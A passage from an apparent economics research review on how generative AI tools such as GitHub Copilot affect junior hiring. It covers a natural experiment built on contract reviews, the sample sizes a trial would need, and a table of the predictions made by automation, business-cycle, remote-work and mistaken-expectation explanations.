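The startups that got the case studies found 44 percent more uses for AI, completed 12 percent more tasks and were 18 percent more likely to win paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times that of the comparison group, although the gains were largest in the top tenth of firms. Their demand for outside investment fell by 39.5 percent. Their demand for labour didn't change, so they wanted about half as much labour per dollar of revenue.

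This is good evidence that AI can let a firm grow without adding staff, but it doesn't settle whether AI substitutes for novices. Total demand for labour can stay level while shifting from juniors to seniors, and young companies have few junior posts to cut. One startup rebuilt the work of a dispatcher, a bookkeeper, a scheduler and collections staff as AI modules. If a new company never creates such jobs, researchers won't see its headcount fall.

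*The Hiring at Top Startups Study (2025)*, a registered survey of entrepreneurs, also examines whether generative AI changes startups' demand for labour. It measures founders' beliefs and what they would prefer to delegate, so it too can't show whom they hire.

### A natural experiment with GitHub Copilot

Raymond and Dillon came closest to the combined trial without randomising anything. They studied 5,414 large firms that already stored their code on GitHub and reviewed their GitHub contracts on a regular schedule. The firms had set their review dates before GitHub began selling Copilot to large organisations in January 2023. A firm with a February review could consider Copilot at a meeting its lawyers, security staff and buyers were already attending, while a firm with a November review had to wait or arrange a separate purchase.

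A year after their review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot than firms still awaiting one. The reviewed firms' monthly hiring of technical staff was 7.6 percent lower, a difference that chance would produce about one time in 25. Departures didn't measurably change. The reviewed firms also advertised fewer technical posts but filled them no more slowly, which suggests they wanted fewer people rather than had trouble finding them.

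If the whole fall came from the firms that bought Copilot because of the review, their quarterly technical hiring fell by about 29 percent. This estimate is much less certain than the 7.6 percent figure, and its plausible range runs from a 61 percent fall to a 9 percent rise.

The fall in hiring was concentrated in junior posts in the technical roles that involve the most coding, such as software engineering. Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot reduced hiring of junior software engineers by about 40 percent. They estimate a fall of about 15 percent for experienced engineers, but can't distinguish it from zero. These separate estimates understate the evidence for a difference between the two groups. Where a firm hired both for the same kind of role, the ratio of junior to experienced recruits fell by 15.5 percent in code-intensive roles relative to other technical roles, which a general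 hiring freeze can't easily explain.

In technical roles with less coding, such as systems and infrastructure engineering, the estimates for junior hiring were positive, though noisy. Juniors may therefore still have been able to enter these companies through those roles, even if they had lost the route through coding-heavy ones. The experienced software engineers whom firms hired were about 1.3 years further past their first degree than those hired before, and more of them had a graduate degree.

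Several checks support Copilot as the cause. Contract reviews before its launch had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews after the launch didn't reduce the hiring of accountants. Technical hiring also fell gradually over several months, whereas an annual budget reset would probably have cut it at once. Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and the study uses GitHub's customer records.

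This is the best evidence so far that both findings can be true of the same tool. In the trial at Microsoft by Cui and colleagues, newer developers appeared to gain most from an earlier version of Copilot, while in Raymond and Dillon's study, firms that adopted Copilot hired fewer junior engineers. But Raymond and Dillon's data end in June 2025, before coding agents came into wide use, and don't cover pay or who did which tasks. They also can't tell whether managers were responding to what Copilot did or to what they expected it to do.

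Copilot probably wasn't the only reason for the slump in technical hiring. Even at firms that never bought it, the monthly hiring rate fell by a third between January 2022 and December 2024. Raymond and Dillon calculate that Copilot accounts for 10 to 51 percent of the fall in technical hiring across their sample, depending on how many adopters responded like those that bought it as a result of a review.

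### How many units a trial needs

Hiring varies a lot between employers, so a trial has to be large. With two equal groups, the number of units in each is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of hiring across units and δ is the difference the trial should detect. The 1.96 gives a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of size δ.

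Suppose units hire an average of 20 juniors a year, with a standard deviation of 12. Detecting a 10 percent fall, or two juniors, takes about 565 units per group. Detecting a 5 percent fall, or one junior, takes about 2,260, because halving the effect quadruples the number of units needed.

| Conditions | To detect a 10% fall | To detect a 5% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Every subsidised unit uses the agents and no other unit does | 565 | 2,260 |
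| The subsidy raises use by 80 percentage points | 880 | 3,530 |
| The subsidy raises use by 20 percentage points | 14,100 | 56,500 |
| As in the first row, but adjusting for each unit's earlier hiring | 290 | 1,150 |

*Units needed in each group. The fall is the one among units that use the agents because of the subsidy. The last row assumes a correlation of 0.7 between earlier and later hiring.*

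The third row helps explain why Raymond and Dillon's estimates of Copilot's own effect are so uncertain, even with thousands of firms. Reaching a review changed whether a firm had Copilot in only about one in five cases. Researchers running a trial should therefore spend their money on a subsidy large enough to change whether most units adopt the tool, even if that means including fewer units.

Collecting each unit's hiring records from before the trial is an inexpensive way to make the estimate more precise. Researchers should also expect some firms to leave. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, five of the 66 firms left before the 24 weeks ended, and two others agreed to take part but never carried out the randomisation. If firms kept leaving at the same rate, about 40 percent would be gone after three years. Researchers could keep tracking employment at those firms through tax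 or social-insurance records.

Few companies have more than 1,000 units that each hire 20 juniors a year, so the organiser would probably have to be an AI supplier with many corporate customers, or a government that subsidises technology for businesses.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Junior hiring | Junior tasks | Junior pay | Output | Jobs that people can't do remotely | Recovery |
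|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates junior tasks | Falls more in subsidised units | Software takes over the simpler ones | Flat or lower | Steady or higher with fewer junior hours | Hiring falls where AI can do the tasks | Only if demand grows or juniors get new tasks |
| Faster work, limited demand | Falls more in subsidised units | Same mix, more done by each junior | Flat or lower | Rises per junior, but little in total | Hiring falls where AI speeds up the work | When customers buy more |
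| Remote work | Falls equally in both groups | Same mix, with less coaching | Flat or lower | Juniors improve more slowly | Little or no fall | When teams work together in person again |
| Business cycle | Falls equally in both groups | Same mix | Slower growth, for seniors too | Stalls or falls | Hiring falls wherever sales are weak | When sales pick up |
| Mistaken expectations | Falls before AI can do the work, perhaps in both groups | Seniors take on more, or work is left undone | Flat or lower | No gain to make up for the missing juniors | Hiring falls wherever managers expect AI to take over | When managers see what AI can't do |

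Random assignment separates the first two explanations from remote work and the business cycle, because both groups face the same economy and have similar remote-work policies. Observational studies have to separate them statistically, which is difficult when the same occupations are exposed to both AI and remote work. Pay data help least in telling the explanations apart, because pay could stay flat under almost all of them.

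To separate automation from faster work, researchers need data on tasks and output. Raymond and Dillon write the labour a firm needs from one group of workers as *L* = *mT*/*a*, where *T* is total work, *m* is the group's share of it and *a* is the amount each worker gets done. Suppose total work grows by 10 percent, juniors' share of it falls from 50 to 40 percent, and each junior gets 25 percent more done. The firm needs about 30 percent less junior labour, since 1.1 × 0.8 / 1.25 is about 0.70. It would need the same reduction if total work and juniors' share of it stayed the same and each junior got 42 percent more done. Hiring records would look identical in the two cases, but task records would show whether juniors' share of the work had fallen.

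Mistaken expectations are the hardest explanation to test, because a manager can act on a belief about AI without using it. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 2,000 American and British managers to watch one of three short videos. Managers who saw evidence that AI displaces workers then planned for fewer staff than those who saw a neutral video. The difference was 0.2 standard deviations, meaning that about 58 percent of the managers who saw the displacement evidence planned for fewer staff than the neutral group's average. They also became much less willing to adopt AI.

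News about AI can reduce planned hiring even when it makes managers want less AI. The effect was larger among managers who had been expecting to hire. But Merritt and colleagues measured intentions right after a two-minute video, and some managers may have changed their minds by the time they had a post to fill.

The combined trial could test the effect of expectations by telling a third group of units at the start that their subsidy will begin in a year. If they cut junior hiring during that year, this would suggest they were acting on expectations, because cheaper AI couldn't yet have done the juniors' work. If they resumed hiring juniors after using the agents for a while, the expectation was probably mistaken. Researchers shouldn't promise the comparison units a later subsidy as a reward for taking part, because that promise could also change their hiring.

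### Designs that are easier to carry out

Staggered rollouts linked to payroll records are the best substitute for the full trial. Raymond and Dillon point out that AI suppliers often sell upgrades and larger usage budgets at scheduled contract reviews, so researchers could repeat their study with coding agents or accounting tools. A supplier could improve the design by randomly choosing which customers to approach first. Payroll records would add workers' pay and age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't link customers to payroll records because the ADP data they use don't identify firms, but ADP or a statistics office could match the two before removing firms' names.

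The main limit of a rollout is that it can measure only the first year or so of hiring, because no comparison group remains once every customer has had the offer. It can't show whether firms later regret having trained too few juniors.

Matching data on adoption to complete employment records comes second. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the ideal data as frequent records of everyone's employment, with age and occupation. Such records would show where people go when an adopter doesn't hire them, and would include new firms and firms that close. Denmark's records, which Humlum and Vestergaard linked to their surveys, are close to this ideal. But complete records don't make the comparison between adopters and other firms fair. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Chandar and Klein Teeselink, *AI and Labor Around the World*, for four problems with such comparisons.

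The first problem is that firms choose whether to adopt AI. The firms that eventually bought Copilot had recruited unusually heavily in 2021. When Raymond and Dillon simply compared them with firms that never bought it, before and after ChatGPT's release, the adopters' technical hiring fell by 10.1 percent relative to the others, while their technical headcount rose by 6.7 percent. Hiring had fallen after the boom, but most of the people hired during it were still there. Neither figure measures the effect of Copilot, but one researcher could conclude from the drop in hiring that AI destroys jobs, and another could conclude from the rise in headcount that it creates them.

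Firms' use of AI is also hard to measure. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, reported adoption in a US government business survey was higher when the questions covered more kinds of AI or more parts of the business. Mislabelling which firms use AI usually makes its effect look smaller. If 80 percent of the firms labelled as adopters use AI and so do 30 percent of the others, a true 10 percent fall in junior hiring will appear as a fall of about 5 percent.

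Anticipation causes a similar error. A firm that stops hiring juniors a year before it buys an AI system will seem to have changed little when the system arrives, because the "before" period already includes the cut.

Finally, the effects of adoption spread to other firms. Comparing adopters with their competitors overstates the jobs lost if the competitors hire the graduates whom adopters turn away, and understates them if the competitors lose customers to adopters and hire fewer juniors themselves. Researchers could measure these effects by subsidising AI adoption for most firms in some cities and few in others, then comparing the unsubsidised firms in the two kinds of city. Better records of AI use wouldn't solve the problem, and neither would randomising firms one by one.

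Studying sudden losses of AI access is the least useful of these designs for learning about hiring. The outages at the customer-support company lasted a few hours at most, which is too short to affect recruitment. A loss lasting months would be more informative, because firms that had replaced juniors with AI would have to start hiring again or let work pile up. In practice, most could switch to another supplier's model. Those that couldn't might still not restart a graduate programme if they expected the loss to be temporary, so a lack of new hiring wouldn't show that AI had never replaced juniors.
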